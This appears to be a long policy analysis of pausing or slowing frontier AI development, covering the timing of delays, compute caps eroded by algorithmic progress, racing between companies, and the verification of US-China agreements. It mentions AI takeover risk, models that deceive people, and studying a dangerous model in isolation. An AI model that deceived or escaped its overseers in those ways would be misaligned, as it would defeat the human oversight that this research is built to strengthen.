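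The delay to Anthropic's next model gives some idea of how a company uses extra time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Better security makes theft less likely, but it does not make the model's goals safer. In the comments, Roger Dearnaley noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That would probably do more for safety than six idle weeks.

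Another commenter asked how anyone could tell whether the delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and already planned to spend the next weeks refining those models. In that case, the announcement would have added little safety work during the six weeks. Outside evaluators with access to the company's records could help settle such questions.

### Amodei's case for an extra year or two

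Amodei's support for pacing depends on the claim that safety research has become much more productive. In the September essay, he argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would not have known what to do with the time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly. He compares slowing down to study their alignment to trying to understand human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

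Current models, by contrast, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", because they show both how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. In terms of Gan's formula, he is saying that σ(F) has risen. Gan considers this a reason for optimism, but not a number a regulator can rely on.

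The idea that safety work can come too early was familiar before 2023. Grace listed it in a 2022 essay among the objections she had heard to slowing down. If such work is of little use far in advance, the objection goes, a delay does no harm but gains little. Larsen and colleagues viewed early delay more favourably, arguing that even a year without useful AI assistants would let the field grow and make progress on serial research.

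Amodei's argument is convincing for experiments that need capable models. It is weaker for theoretical work, which people could have done in 2023 without such models. If each step of that work depends on the one before, better experiments today cannot make up for the missing years.

Other critics accept that the time is useful now but doubt that a year or two is enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI speeds up safety research. The US lead over China is shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate the agreement.

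Mowshowitz questions whether good practice at AI companies can solve the problem at all. He agrees that safeguards deal with most of the practical problems of today's systems. But he complains that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that careful operation and moderate caution will also be enough for far more capable AI. Success with present models is good evidence for Amodei's view only if the same methods work on more capable ones.

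In the November essay, Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI could not be built safely. He does not give a rate of safety progress, but one can calculate the rate his hopes require. To halve a 20% risk in two years, research must remove 29% of the remaining risk each year. To reduce it to 1% in the same time, research must remove 78% a year. At 10% a year, reaching 1% would take 28 years.

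The value of extra time also depends on the starting risk. According to Dearnaley, Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of catastrophe at 15% to 25%, while the AI Futures Project's example starts from 75%. Cutting the risk to 1% would take about three years from 20% and almost five years from 75%, using the very high safety-research productivity that Gan fitted to that example and ignoring any danger during the wait. So someone who shares Amodei's view of the danger could expect much more from a two-year slowdown than Lifland does, even if they agreed about how productive safety research is.

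## Is a year of delay worth more early or late?

A year of delay is worth most when AI models are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them but still fairly safe to keep running. That moment may come at the very start of the dangerous period or well into it, depending on how quickly safety research improves as AI gets stronger. Starting too late is probably the worse mistake, because the danger may already have begun and careful developers may no longer be able to stop.

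### The case for late delay

People who work on AI safety often call the period shortly before developers deploy the critical models "crunch time". In *Slowing AI*, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman concludes that extra time during this period is roughly more valuable than extra time earlier, but that the size of the difference is unclear even for a single goal. During crunch time, researchers will have stronger models to study and to help with the work, and a clearer idea of what the critical models look like. The safety field will probably be larger and governments more attentive. A company will also be able to put in the extra resources needed to make a particular model safe (the "alignment tax"), which it can't do before the model exists.

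The philosopher Toby Ord made a related point in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), where he argues that people are nearsighted about the future. Someone who spends a decade on a distant danger may pick the wrong danger or the wrong part of it, or do work that others would have done anyway with better tools. Ord thought it plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later. In a survey he cites, the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040.

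Other kinds of work are worth more early. Ord lists changing a mistaken strategy, gaining lasting skills or influence, and recruiting people who will recruit others. An early hour of recruitment might produce a hundred hours of work later. He also lists research whose steps must be done in order, but he was least sure about this reason because the business examples he knew of needed a head start of a couple of years at most.

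The growth of the field is a weaker reason to prefer late delay than it seems. Suppose the field grows by 20% a year, strong models appear at the start of year five, and disaster threatens at the end of that year. A one-year pause in any of those years moves the threat to the end of year six, so the total amount of safety work is the same. A pause in year one also delays strong models until year six, so researchers have them for only one year, when the field is 2.5 times its original size. A pause in year five gives researchers two years with strong models, when the field is 2.1 and then 2.5 times its original size. The later pause allows 83% more work on strong models, but only because researchers have them for longer.

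### Bostrom's phases

Bostrom accounts for the advantage of studying the real system when he calculates the best launch date. Phase 1 lasts until a system capable of becoming superintelligence exists. Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between that point and full deployment, and he divides it into four parts.

| Phase | What researchers can do | Length | Safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Study weaker systems and develop theory | Until the system exists | Moderate |
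| 2a | Probe and adjust the real system under controlled conditions | Weeks to months | Very rapid |
| 2b | Continue with help from advanced AI, after solving the easiest problems | About a year | Fast |
| 2c | Work on harder problems | Several years | Moderate |
| 2d | Do fundamental research or design new kinds of AI | Indefinite | Very slow |

An example with invented rates shows why this leads to a short pause. Suppose research removes 10% of the remaining risk a year in phases 1 and 2c, 90% a year in phase 2a, which lasts three months, and 50% a year in phase 2b, which lasts one year. If the system already exists and has a launch risk of 20%, phase 2a lowers the risk to 11% and phase 2b lowers it to 5.6%. Another year, in phase 2c, would remove only about 0.6 percentage points, while 2.5% of people would die of ordinary causes in Bostrom's basic model. For people alive today, the best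 pause therefore lasts 15 months.

The phases also give a reason to hurry through phase 1 before pausing, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally take five years to build. With the same 15-month pause afterward, the launch risk would be 3.3%. If developers could build the system at once and then pause for 15 months, the risk would be 5.6%, but the launch would come five years earlier. In the basic model, people alive today would live another 1,282 years on average with the fast route and 1,164 with the slow one.

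Only the second half of the slogan holds up well when the assumptions change. With the actual global death rate of 0.8% a year, the fast route's advantage shrinks to about 1%. Even with a background hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of survival is 96% on the slow route and 94% on the fast one. So anyone who gives much weight to future generations should prefer the slow route, with a longer pause at the end of it.

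Bostrom also assumes that the burst of progress in phase 2 is just as large however short phase 1 was. That may be too optimistic, because researchers can probe a new system quickly only if they already have the tools, trained staff and a plan, and a rushed phase 1 leaves less time to prepare these.

Another advantage of late delay is that people can test the system and use the results to decide how long to wait. In one version of the model, the launch risk is initially unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, researchers run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. The average risk is 40% just before the first test, and falls to 24% after a pass or rises to 64% after a failure. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing,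 which a pause of fixed length doesn't allow. Bostrom notes that this helps only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

### What if nobody can stop at the end?

Developers who take the fast route are betting that the final pause will happen. If it never does, they launch at a risk of 20%, while those who took five years launch at 12%. With the actual death rate, people alive today could then expect another 1,120 years on the fast route and 1,191 on the slow one. If the pause does happen, the fast route gains them only about 16 years, so it is the better choice only if the chance of a pause is at least 82%. With the basic model's higher death rate, the fast route is better whether or not the pause happens.

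It would be hard to be that confident today. Bostrom notes that it is unclear which developer is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. A competitor would soon catch up with a company that stopped alone. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that the biggest data centres were idle.

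The world may also become more dangerous just when a pause would be most useful. Bostrom says systems slightly weaker than the critical one could lead to new bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones or a major war over AI.

A late pause could also last too long, because people often put off an unpleasant step each time its date arrives. Bostrom worries about this mainly where one actor or an international body controls the launch, since competitors would otherwise force a decision.

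### The case for early delay

Safety knowledge that researchers gain early protects every later model, as long as it still applies. In Gan's main scenario, a one-month pause at the start reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117. The benefit shrinks the later the pause begins, and from month 15.9 a pause does more harm than good. Moving the freed compute to safety research raises the initial benefit to 0.255 but delays the turning point only to month 16.7.

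Late pauses do badly in this scenario because the newest models are dangerous even while development is paused. At the end of the full-speed climb, the state hazard is about 0.6 a month, which would mean a 45% chance of catastrophe within a month if it stayed at that level. Most of the danger has also passed by then, so there is little left that new knowledge could help prevent.

Bostrom and Gan differ here mainly about when AI can cause a catastrophe. In Bostrom's model, it can do so only when people launch it, so researchers can study the finished system without adding to the AI risk. Gan assumes that the models are already in use and can cause a catastrophe at any time. A late pause is therefore much safer if the developer can keep its newest model isolated while people study it. In practice, however, companies use their best models to write code and do research long before they sell them.

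Late delay also looks better if the danger continues after the climb, because safety research done late then lowers the risk for all the time that follows. Allowing only older models to help with AI research mainly slows the last part of the climb. This rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 30 percentage points if the state hazard continues after the climb, compared with 7 in Gan's main scenario. But across ten sets of assumptions about safety research, the rule's effect ranges from a 36-point fall to a 12-point rise. A pause that moves compute to safety research lowers the probability under all ten, by between 21 and 68 points, though Gan starts the pause at its best date in each case.

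Another reason to start early is that a government planning to slow AI at the last moment would have to recognise that moment without knowing in advance when it will come. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives an 80% range of three to a hundred years for when AI will transform the world. He warns that this uncertainty is unlikely to clear up until the transformation is happening, when only "knee-jerk" responses will be possible.

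Governments need more notice for some measures than for others. The AI Futures Project thinks the US could already require its companies to pace development with "little setup time". Other measures take longer. The group also recommends that the government learn to measure the capabilities of frontier models, so that it can adjust the compute rules as the models improve. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an August 2026 interview, Ord wants governments to hedge against AI arriving early while they build institutions and treaties that may take many years.

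### When is a later pause better?

Gan compares two pauses of equal length, after which the company resumes the same path of development. Let the earlier pause start at time t₁ and the later one at t₂, and let the climb end at T without a pause. λ is the hazard rate on the path without a pause, and z₁ and z₂ are the extra safety knowledge from each pause that still applies to a given later model. E₁ and E₂ are the hazards that people face during the pauses themselves. The later pause leaves a lower total risk if

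∫ from t₂ to T of λ(e^(−z₁) − e^(−z₂)) dt > ∫ from t₁ to t₂ of λ(1 − e^(−z₁)) dt + E₂ − E₁.

The left side is the extra protection the later pause gives to everything after it. The first term on the right is the protection lost between the two dates, when the earlier pause would already have helped. The rest is the added danger of pausing with a more capable model. So the usefulness of safety research has to grow enough to make up for the hazard people face without its protection in the meantime.

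Research can become more useful over time because stronger models may make it more productive and because knowledge gained later has less time to go out of date. Gan tests both effects in a twelve-month pause with extra compute for safety, starting from a 75% risk if development continues at full speed.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that survives the whole climb | Best start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
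|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | Month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting brings a noticeable gain only when both effects are present. By month 9.2, in the last row, research is 22% more productive than at the start, and 14% more of what researchers learn survives to any given later model. Together these make the knowledge from the pause 39% more useful. Waiting does little harm because capability has covered only 18% of the climb and about 6% of the full-speed hazard has passed. With approximate numbers, the left side of the formula is 0.14 and the right side is 0.09, of which 0.07 is lost protection and 0.02 is extra danger during the pause. The final risk is 27%, compared with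 30% for pausing at once.

The example also shows that starting too late is worse than starting too early. A pause that starts nine months before the best date lowers the risk by 3 percentage points less than one that starts on that date. Under the same assumptions, a pause that starts at month 17, about eight months after the best date, lowers the risk by only about 7 points instead of 47.9, and one that starts half a month later than that raises it. People who are unsure where they are in the climb should therefore start earlier than the date they think is best.

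When the climb is slower, the best time to start the pause is later. If the full-speed climb takes 36 months instead of 18, and both effects are present, the best time is month 26.1. Pausing then lowers the risk by 50 points, compared with 43.8 for pausing immediately. All these figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments about the danger and on Gan's illustrative assumptions about research, so the pattern is more informative than the exact months.

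A risk ceiling can move the pause earlier or later. In the last case in the table, a ceiling of 0.15 a month allows the pause to start only between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, twelve months of research is not yet productive enough to keep the final models under the ceiling. If it starts later, the hazard has already exceeded the ceiling. The best permitted start is month 13.5, which lowers the risk by 43.2 points. Starting at month 9.2 would lower it by 47.9 points, and pausing at once by 44.8, so complying with the ceiling raises the total risk in this comparison.

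A ceiling of 0.15 is also very loose, since it allows a 14% chance of catastrophe in a single month. With a ceiling of 0.0492, which is close to the AI Futures Project's example, no twelve-month pause of this kind works. A pause at the start would have to last 35.5 months. With a ceiling of 0.30, the pause can start at month 9.2, which is again the best time.

### Saving the lead for later

A careful developer that slows down alone can use up the lead it needs to slow down later. Suppose it is six months ahead of a less careful rival. If it pauses for four months now, it can pause for only two months later without falling behind. Stein-Perlman therefore advises people who want to slow AI now to preserve the leaders' advantage as far as possible.

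How a delay affects the leaders' advantage depends on the policy that causes it. A temporary ban on the largest training runs stops the leaders while smaller companies catch up. A higher price for compute slows all companies about equally, and keeping research ideas from spreading slows the followers more than the leaders. A national rule can protect one company's lead over its domestic rivals but use up the country's lead over other countries.

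Political support may not run out in the same way. Stein-Perlman argues that rules to slow AI now would mostly make similar rules more likely later. Bostrom fears that people might conclude that an early pause was pointless and refuse to accept another. Each could be right about a different kind of measure. A rule that creates inspectors and ways to measure risk leaves governments better prepared, whereas a pause that ends without visible results gives critics a reason to oppose the next one.

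These considerations favour preparing early even if most of the delay comes late. In the July 2026 letter that IFP describes, AI company employees asked the US government for this kind of preparation.

### Which arrival dates deserve the most effort?

People who want to reduce the risk also have to decide which arrival dates to prepare for. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions the common view that they should concentrate on AI arriving very soon. The usual reasons for that view are that few people are ready for such an early arrival and that the danger would be greatest. The paper compares leverage across worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Leverage here means how much good someone's work would do if a given date turned out to be right.

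The value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be without one. Forethought's two authors each estimate that future's value from the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes and bad values. One puts it at 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and the other at 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. By the first author's estimates, lowering takeover risk by one percentage point does 29% more good in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, and by the second's it does 54% more.

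Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage that, so they should focus on early dates. It thinks donors should focus on dates closer to 2035, since spending tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two is hard. People trying to improve how the future goes if there is no takeover, for example by preventing AI-assisted coups, should probably plan for dates more than ten years away. Forethought calls this a rough research note and says it might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

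These estimates do not give the value of a deliberate delay from 2027 to 2035. In Forethought's later scenarios, AI takes longer partly because progress is harder, which also slows the final acceleration and gives institutions more time to respond. A pause changes the date without making progress harder, and an overhang of unused compute could make the acceleration faster after the pause ends. The main reason for the low value in 2045 is that Forethought expects authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence if AI arrives later. That reason applies more directly to a pause, because a pause by the US alone would give China more time to catch up.

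## How much delay does a pause or a compute limit really buy?

A pause or a compute limit usually delays a dangerous outcome by less than its official length. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start of the climb postpones the end of the climb by only 5.2 months, because the company resumes with far more chips. Better algorithms can also weaken a compute limit, and rivals may continue anyway.

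### Better algorithms erode a compute cap

A cap on the size of training runs doesn't stop researchers from finding ways to train the same model with less compute. Suppose that, with today's methods, a dangerous system would need R times as much compute as the cap allows. If training efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the compute needed after t years is R/g^t times the cap. The cap stops working when this ratio reaches 1, so it lasts

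ln R / ln g years.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That makes g about 2.8. At that rate, a cap ten times below what the system needs would last 2.2 years, and one a hundred times below would last 4.4 years.

The delay is shorter than that, because the system would have taken time to arrive even without the cap. Suppose the cap freezes training runs at today's largest size, and their compute would otherwise have quadrupled every year, the growth rate Gan uses. Without the cap, developers would take about 11 months to reach a system that needs ten times today's compute. With it, they would take 2.2 years, so the cap delays the system by about 15 months.

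The table repeats the calculation for the ends of the 95% confidence interval of Ho and colleagues, which runs from 5 to 14 months.

| Required compute halves every | 10-fold cap lasts | Delay obtained | 100-fold cap lasts | Delay obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3.9 years | 2.7 years | 7.8 years | 5.4 years |
| 8 months | 2.2 years | 1.3 years | 4.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 5 months | 1.4 years | 0.6 years | 2.8 years | 1.3 years |

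These data end before AI began to do much of the research itself, so progress may now be faster. If AI made algorithmic progress twice as fast as in the central estimate, the 10-fold cap would last 1.1 years and add only about 5 months of delay. But a cap that also covered the compute for experiments would slow the search for better algorithms, though less than proportionally. Gan assumes that a company with a quarter of the research compute still works at half the speed.

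*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of running models, not the compute needed to train them. A company can cut the cost of running a model by training a smaller one for longer, which may even raise the training compute. Putting 13 into the formula would wrongly imply that a 10-fold cap lasts 11 months, less than half the central estimate.

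A regulator can keep a compute cap effective by lowering it every year. At the central estimate, the cap would have to fall by about 65% a year to keep the same system out of reach. After a few years it would cover much smaller computers, which many more people own.

### Hardware accumulates during a pause

A pause has a similar weakness if companies keep installing chips while it lasts, because they can use the extra compute afterwards to make up part of the lost time.

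In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. Let research speed be 1 when this growth begins.

1. At full speed, capacity grows from 1 to 2^1.5 over the 18 months. On a scale where the first year of research counts as 1, the whole climb takes 2^1.5 − 1, or 1.83 units of research.
2. After a 12-month pause, capacity starts at 2, so a year of research now counts as 2.
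3. The company still needs 1.83 units. It completes them in t years, where 2 × (2^t − 1) = 1.83, which gives 0.94 years, or 11.2 months.
4. The climb therefore ends after 23.2 months instead of 18, a delay of 5.2 months.

Better models also speed up research in this scenario, but they do so equally on both paths, so that effect cancels out.

Gan's formula gives the following delays for other pauses.

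| Pause starts in | 6-month pause | 12-month pause | 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 2.4 months | 5.2 months | 12.5 months |
| Month 6 | 3.3 months | 7.0 months | 15.9 months |
| Month 12 | 4.4 months | 9.3 months | 19.7 months |
| Month 17 | 5.7 months | 11.5 months | 23.3 months |

A late pause keeps more of its length because little of the climb remains in which to catch up.

The early pause is a poor choice when the leader has a rival. It delays the final system by only five months, but the first milestone after the pause still arrives a full year late. That uses up a year of the leader's lead, giving the rival time to overtake.

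We don't know how much hardware would pile up during a pause. Gan assumes compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules, but a long pause could discourage investment. If compute doubled once during the twelve months instead of twice, the delay would rise from 5.2 to 8.4 months. However, companies have already ordered a lot of hardware. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years, so chips would keep arriving during a pause that began now.

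A regulator can also prevent the catch-up by limiting research after the pause. The company's compute quadruples during the twelve months, so it can then keep its original pace with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. If the regulator caps capability research at that share, every milestone arrives exactly a year late, and the company can use the rest for customers or safety research.

### Is catching up dangerous?

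The catch-up shortens the delay, but in Gan's scenario it also lowers the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard while the first model stays in use. The company then passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster, which subtracts 0.201. As a result, the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, from 75% to about 70%.

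The benefit of a pause depends on starting it early, because later models are more dangerous to keep in use. If nobody learns anything from a 12-month pause, starting it after month 12.8 raises the risk. If the climb at full speed takes 36 months, the cutoff is month 30, and a pause at the start lowers the risk by only 2.3 points.

These results again assume that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed (a ζ of 1). People who worry about overhang usually expect rushed steps to be more dangerous than that. If the step hazard at full speed stays the same but ζ is above about 1.6, a pause without learning raises the risk because the climb after it is faster.

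No existing measurement of ζ settles this. The AI Futures Project warns that compute left unused under an international agreement could produce a very fast takeoff when the agreement ends, and Bostrom lists overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. Both warnings are reasons to limit the speed of AI development after a pause, but they are much weaker reasons to reject a pause, because the same assumption makes a steady slowdown more attractive.

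### Research can continue under another name

Some capability research may also continue from the first day of a pause. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that outsiders find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, and some safety work makes models more capable.

Gan tests a case in which safety research advances capability one fifth as well as capability research. Suppose the company moves all its capability compute to safety during a pause, so that safety research has 55% of the total. Capability still rises at 46% of full speed, even though the company follows the rule. By the same arithmetic as before, a 12-month pause at the start delays the end of the climb by 3.0 months instead of 5.2.

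Such a pause can still be worthwhile, since the compute also produces safety knowledge. Across the whole scenario, the spillover reduces the benefit of a one-year pause with extra safety research from 54.8 to 48.7 percentage points. Sending all compute to customers would avoid the spillover but lower the risk by only 12.3 points, because safety research would slow down too.

Limits on research compute slow progress less than proportionally, even when companies obey them fully. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates that halving the share of compute that goes to capability research, from 50% to 25%, lengthens the climb only from 18 to 22.1 months. This is because half the compute still gives 71% of the speed, and the slowed company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. Cutting the share to 5% would lengthen the climb to about 33 months.

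### What if only one company slows down?

If one company stops and its competitors continue, the first dangerous system may arrive almost on schedule. Gan models three companies that compete for a commercial prize but share the risk of catastrophe. They finish development in 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff.

The gap comes from what each company counts. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.083. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. The racing figure has three parts:

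- 0.0025 because companies prefer profits sooner
- 0.005 because each bears only a third of the danger it creates
- 0.075 because arriving earlier improves its chance of winning the prize

The last and largest part is partly an assumption. Gan chose how much arriving early matters so that racing companies would put half their compute into capability research. The calculation shows how strong competition must be to explain such a race, not how strong it is among real companies. The 69 months also depend on the starting risk. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lengthens the climb to about 48 months.

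Suppose one of the three companies cuts its capability research to 0.06% of compute, the share that the common rule would set. The other two reduce their shares from 50% to 35%, since winning the prize is now easier. They finish after about 20 months, so one company's cut delays the first arrival by about two months. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the common rule achieves.

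Safety requirements without a speed limit can even shorten the climb. If the audits in the White House accord led every company to put 25% of its compute into safety research, the companies in this model would raise capability research to 75% and finish the climb in just under 16 months. The risk would still fall, to 54%, because the extra safety work outweighs the extra speed.

More competitors also means less time. In Gan's model, two companies take 27.7 months and four take 14.6. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds the same tendency in a model where companies divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. Splitting the industry into more companies shifts resources towards speed, which brings advanced AI sooner and makes disaster more likely when it arrives.

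In their model, a compute limit can also delay advanced AI while making its eventual launch more dangerous. More resources per company always bring the expected arrival forward, so a limit on resources delays it. But the effect of resources on the danger of the system that finally arrives reverses at a critical market size, so a limit increases that danger on only one side of it. Above the critical size, companies race even though reaching advanced AI has a negative expected value for them.

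### When would rivals slow down on their own?

Rivals may limit their speed without government intervention if the danger is large enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance at every moment, while a safety threshold advances at a fixed rate. A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both risk a disaster that would end their profits.

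The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs. In one example, safety research advances at half the firms' maximum speed, and the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 per unit of time. Below 0.5, no equilibrium based on the firms' current positions keeps both at the pace of safety research. Above 1, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because even a firm whose rival never slows down gains by pausing briefly. Between the cutoffs, either racing or keeping to the pace of safety research can be an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

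Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this middle range with a hazard of 0.9. Both firms would be better off if both paced. But if the leader slows down and the rival keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.340, compared with 0.345 for racing at once. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race.

Faster safety research favours pacing in this model, since firms give up less by waiting for it. If safety advances at 90% of the maximum speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The delay also shrinks, with firms that keep pace with safety taking only 11% longer than racing firms, compared with twice as long in the first example.

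Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm that hides its internal models can build a larger advantage before its rival notices and responds. In the middle range, firms can sustain pacing only if they reveal new models quickly enough, whereas above the upper cutoff they can sustain it with any fixed lag. A rule that requires companies to report internal models might therefore produce more delay than you would expect from its text, because it gives competitors a reason to trust one another.

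### How long can the US afford to wait?

Domestic rules can solve the problem among American companies, but they leave Chinese companies free to continue. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. Here, "lead" means the second figure, which is the longest the leader could pause before the rival caught up.

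The lead can be longer than the gap because a follower learns from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, lets the follower close a fixed share δ of the capability gap each month by copying, in addition to its own research. If u is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

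ln(1 + u)/δ months.

For a follower that had been keeping pace, this is (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u times the original gap. A six-month gap becomes a twelve-month lead if u is about 3.9, which means that copying provides 80% of the follower's progress. Copying would have to provide 94% of that progress for a four-month gap to become a twelve-month lead, and 58% for an eight-month gap.

Nobody has measured that share, so the twelve-month figure is uncertain. If the follower made all its progress through its own research, it would catch up in six months. If it also had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

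In Gan's scenario, if the US has a twelve-month lead and uses all of it for a pause with extra safety research, the global probability of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. This assumes that the first country to finish developing its AI also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If it can't, the other country finishes too, with weaker safety research, and the probability falls only from 99% to 94%. The value of a unilateral pause therefore depends largely on whether the first country to finish can end that danger.

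Some domestic rules increase the global risk when the rival keeps racing. A monthly risk ceiling lowers the danger from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. It slows the leader mainly in the late stages of development, so the follower catches up when both countries have very dangerous models. Setting minimum shares of compute spreads the delay more evenly, and shares of 5% for capability research and 25% for safety cut the global risk to 41%.

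The leader could also slow down until it is barely ahead of the follower. If it puts 0.85% of compute into capability research and does no extra safety work, it finishes after 47 months, a delay of well over two years. But the global risk is still 72%, and 59 of those 72 points come from the follower, a country that the rule does not cover.

### How long would an agreement hold?

A mutual pause can last longer than the leader's lead. For the first twelve months it does little better than a unilateral pause, with a global risk of 27% instead of 29%. The risk falls to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36, again assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger from both.

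Compute continues to grow during such a pause, so a country that cheats later catches up faster. A follower that secretly resumes on the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen capability. If it waits one year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two, it needs 5.7 months. Inspectors therefore have less time to discover a violation the longer the pause lasts, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

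Gan asks when both countries would still prefer to comply. Inspections must be frequent enough to deter cheating but must not cost more than either country gains from the agreement. In the main example, a 32% chance of catching a violation in time is enough to deter cheating. As the response time shrinks, keeping the chance that high requires more monitoring, and after month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

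| Terms of the agreement | Last month in which both countries would comply |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| One month needed to restart after an alarm | 14.8 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

The dates come from payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, so they are not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The more reliable finding is that a long pause needs better verification at the end than at the beginning, as long as hidden compute can grow. This is a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's plan, which includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. The plan calls for inspectors to count chips and audit data centres. Limiting the production of new chips would help more directly, because it would slow the growth in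 hidden compute that makes cheating faster.

Gan's agreement may look more fragile than it is because a cheating follower counts as successful once it passes the leader's frozen capability. But in the scenario, the leader would still reach the end of the climb first, at month 39.6, even if it waited out a 36-month pause without responding. A temporary lead might bring no lasting advantage, which would leave less reason to cheat.

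### Export controls as a test

US export controls on AI chips are the closest thing to a real trial of a compute limit. They delay Chinese developers but not American ones, so they don't postpone the first dangerous system if an American company builds it. They can still lengthen the US lead, which gives the US more room to slow down.

The hardware gap between the US and China is large. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

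That hardware gap has produced a much smaller gap in capability. At the central estimate of training efficiency, a developer with 7% of the compute would need about 2.6 years of algorithmic progress to catch up, and still 13 months if its compute also quadrupled every year. Yet the AI Futures Project puts the rival only four to eight months behind. The comparison is rough, since two data centres don't represent two countries and companies trained today's models on earlier hardware. But it suggests Chinese developers make up for much of the shortage in other ways.

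One way was to move part of the restricted work abroad. For years, Chinese companies used Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, without importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*.

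According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if this route is closed completely. If Moonshot's underlying progress continued at the same rate, its newest model would be about three months older on average than with releases every six months. If each release were instead the same size of step as before, Moonshot would progress at half its old speed and fall another six months behind where it would have been every year. This is one company's expectation about a complete loss of access, so the actual delay could be much smaller.

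Controls also give Chinese companies a reason to replace American chips. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) reports DeepSeek's statement that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models. This traffic involves running the model, which is usually easier to move to new hardware than training, and the statement doesn't prove that DeepSeek switched because of the controls. But each company that learns to use Huawei's chips gives Huawei another customer and reduces the effect of future American restrictions. For now, Huawei's low output limits how much Chinese companies can replace American chips.

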